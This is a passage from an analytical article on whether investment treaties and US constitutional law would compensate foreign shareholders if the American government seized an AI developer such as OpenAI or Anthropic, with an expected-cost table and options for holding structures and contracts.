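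The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Owners can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Foreign owners can too, normally on condition that their own country lets Americans sue its government. The Supreme Court settled in 1931 that the amendment protects foreigners, in a case that arose from the same requisition as the Norwegian one. A Russian shipping company had lost its contracts for two ships in 1917, and the justices held that it was entitled to compensation even though the United States did not recognise the Soviet government.

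If the United States seized an AI developer, all its shareholders could demand the market value in an American court, whatever the government's reasons. American courts can also stop a seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do this, and the government returned the mills. No investment tribunal can act that quickly or force a government to return what it seized.

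A treaty therefore mainly gives foreign investors a second forum, where the host state does not choose all the arbitrators. That would matter most if Congress barred claims in American courts or if judges deferred heavily to the president. It might also matter if the government refused to reveal classified evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Pentagon had rightly cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, because doing so would have exposed military secrets. Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to a simple claim for the value of seized shares, since the owner need not show why the government took them.

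A treaty can also help shareholders where American law treats the loss as the company's alone. In 2008 the government demanded almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued on behalf of itself and others. In 2015 a judge held that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court held that Starr could not bring this claim, because any claim belonged to AIG. A government that demanded shares from an AI developer could rely on the same rule, especially if the developer's managers had agreed under pressure.

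Many investment tribunals let minority shareholders claim for a fall in the value of their shares. The United States has argued that its treaties do not allow this, so it would probably contest such a claim from a Singaporean fund whose stake the government had diluted.

Investors can't normally seek damages in both domestic courts and arbitration, because American agreements require a claimant to give up its right to seek damages for the same measure in domestic courts. The claimant must also file for arbitration within three years of learning about the breach and the loss. The AIG lawsuit took more than six years, so a fund that tried the American courts first could easily lose its treaty claim while waiting for a judgment.

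### What a seizure might cost under treaties

The expected cost of treaty claims is the company's value multiplied by four fractions: the share that foreigners hold, the share of those holdings that an arbitration treaty covers, the chance that a tribunal finds the state liable, and the share of the award that investors collect. If the government takes an $800 billion developer without paying and foreigners hold 15 per cent, their stake is worth $120 billion. If treaties cover 20 per cent of that stake, the claims are worth $24 billion. With a 25 per cent chance of liability and 90 per cent of the award collected, the expected cost is $5.4 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the company's value.

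All those figures are illustrative. The table replaces them with published figures for OpenAI where these exist and labels the remaining assumptions.

| Factor | Illustration | OpenAI | Basis for the OpenAI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $800 billion | $852 billion | Its March 2026 funding round |
| Held by foreigners | 15% | 15% | SoftBank's 13%, plus 2% assumed for all others |
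| Foreign holdings covered by an arbitration treaty | 20% | 3.3% | Assumes that treaties cover a quarter of the other 2%, or 0.5% of the company |
| Chance of liability | 25% | 29% | Share of concluded treaty cases in which investors won money, according to UNCTAD |
| Share of the award collected | 90% | 66% | Share of ICSID damages awards that states paid or settled, according to Arent Fox |
| Expected cost | $5.4 billion | $0.8 billion | |

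The result for OpenAI is about 0.1 per cent of the company's value. A government that wanted to control the most advanced AI models would not change its plans over that sum.

The two general rates are only rough substitutes, because an outright seizure gives investors a stronger claim than average and a self-judging clause gives the state a stronger defence. The United States would probably also pay more reliably than the average losing state, as it did in the Norwegian case. If investors collected their awards in full, the expected cost would rise only to $1.2 billion.

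Treaty coverage matters most to the expected cost because, although the same percentage change in any factor has the same effect, coverage could realistically change the most. The chance of liability could range from about 5 per cent, if arbitrators accepted the security exception, to perhaps 90 per cent if they rejected it. Even at 90 per cent, the expected cost would be only $2.5 billion. If SoftBank's shares had treaty protection, however, covered holdings would rise from 0.5 to 13.5 per cent of the company, and the expected cost would be $22 billion with the other figures unchanged.

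Anthropic's shareholders may be better protected because GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead a large funding round. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. If investors from Singapore and South Korea held 3 per cent, which is only a guess, the same method gives an expected cost of about $2.2 billion. A higher valuation would raise that cost proportionally.

The constitutional claim is far larger than any of these sums because it covers every shareholder. If American courts had only a 10 per cent chance of awarding OpenAI's owners its full value, the expected cost would be $85 billion, about a hundred times the treaty figure. Treaty claims therefore add little financial deterrence while American courts work normally. If Congress or the president managed to close those courts to the owners, only the treaty claims would remain, and they would be too small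 to replace the lost protection.

### Steps that investors and governments could take in advance

No large AI developer or foreign shareholder is publicly known to have arranged its affairs with a seizure in mind, so most of the options below are inferred from the treaties and past cases.

**Early holding structures.** SoftBank could hold its OpenAI shares through a company in Singapore, and an Emirati or Qatari fund could use one in Oman. Both countries' agreements with the United States contain denial-of-benefits clauses, so the company would need real offices, staff and business in the country where it was set up. SoftBank could realistically do this because it already invests widely in Asia, but moving a holding worth tens of billions of dollars could trigger taxes and an American security review.

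A country with an older treaty would offer better protection. The 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina allows investor arbitration, and its security clause is not self-judging. An investor with a substantial Argentine business could be in a stronger legal position than one from Singapore. However, a Japanese or Gulf fund running its AI investments from Buenos Aires would look odd, which would suggest that its purpose was treaty protection. Arranging an investment for that purpose is permissible only until a dispute is foreseeable, after which it is an abuse.

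Timing is a problem for Anthropic's shareholders in particular. A minister has threatened the company with compulsion, and the president has threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences". If the government took control of Anthropic in 2027, it could argue that anyone who moved shares after February 2026 had seen the dispute coming. An investor in a developer on good terms with the government would have a better answer to that argument, although that relationship might change quickly. New investors can avoid the problem most easily, by choosing the right company to invest through before they buy any shares.

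A developer may one day sign a contract that gives the government step-in rights, which would let it take over the developer's operations if a specified event occurs. The contract might be for defence work, access to federal land and power, or a loan. It could define the event, limit how long the government stays in control, set a formula for compensation and send disputes to arbitration.

The main advantage of a contract is that the developer itself could claim, in effect on behalf of all its American shareholders, which an investment treaty would not allow. The contract could also provide for arbitrators with security clearance to rule within weeks on whether the specified event had happened. This would make it much riskier for officials to falsely find that a model was dangerous.

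An Indian court set aside the award that Devas had won under its contract. To keep American courts from doing the same, a developer should ask for a legal seat of arbitration outside the United States. American law also excuses the government from a contract when a general public measure prevents performance, much as Devas's contract did. The developer's contract would therefore have to require payment even if the government acted under its security powers.

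American agencies would resist all this. Disputes over federal contracts normally go to specialised boards or the Court of Federal Claims, and an agency may agree to binding arbitration only under guidance issued in consultation with the attorney general. A foreign seat would be even harder to get. A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the government wants something it can't easily get elsewhere. The Anthropic dispute suggests that even then a government may prefer to punish a supplier that insists on conditions.

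The Energy Charter Treaty, under which the Yukos shareholders won, offers a useful model for narrower security clauses. Its security exception is self-judging, but it does not apply to the article on expropriation. A member state can decide for itself that security requires it to take over a power company, but it must still pay for it. A clause of this kind would let governments act on real dangers while removing the financial incentive to invent them.

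Japan would gain most from persuading the United States to accept such a rule, because SoftBank has no arbitration right at all. The two governments would need to agree on arbitration and the exception, and Congress would have to approve. The United States opposed any review of its reasons in the Seda case. It might be more willing to promise compensation, because the Fifth Amendment already requires it to pay.

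Such a promise would do little to expose a pretext, and it would take years to negotiate. An investor worried about a seizure in the near future would do better to look at its holding structure and the contracts that developers are now signing with the government.
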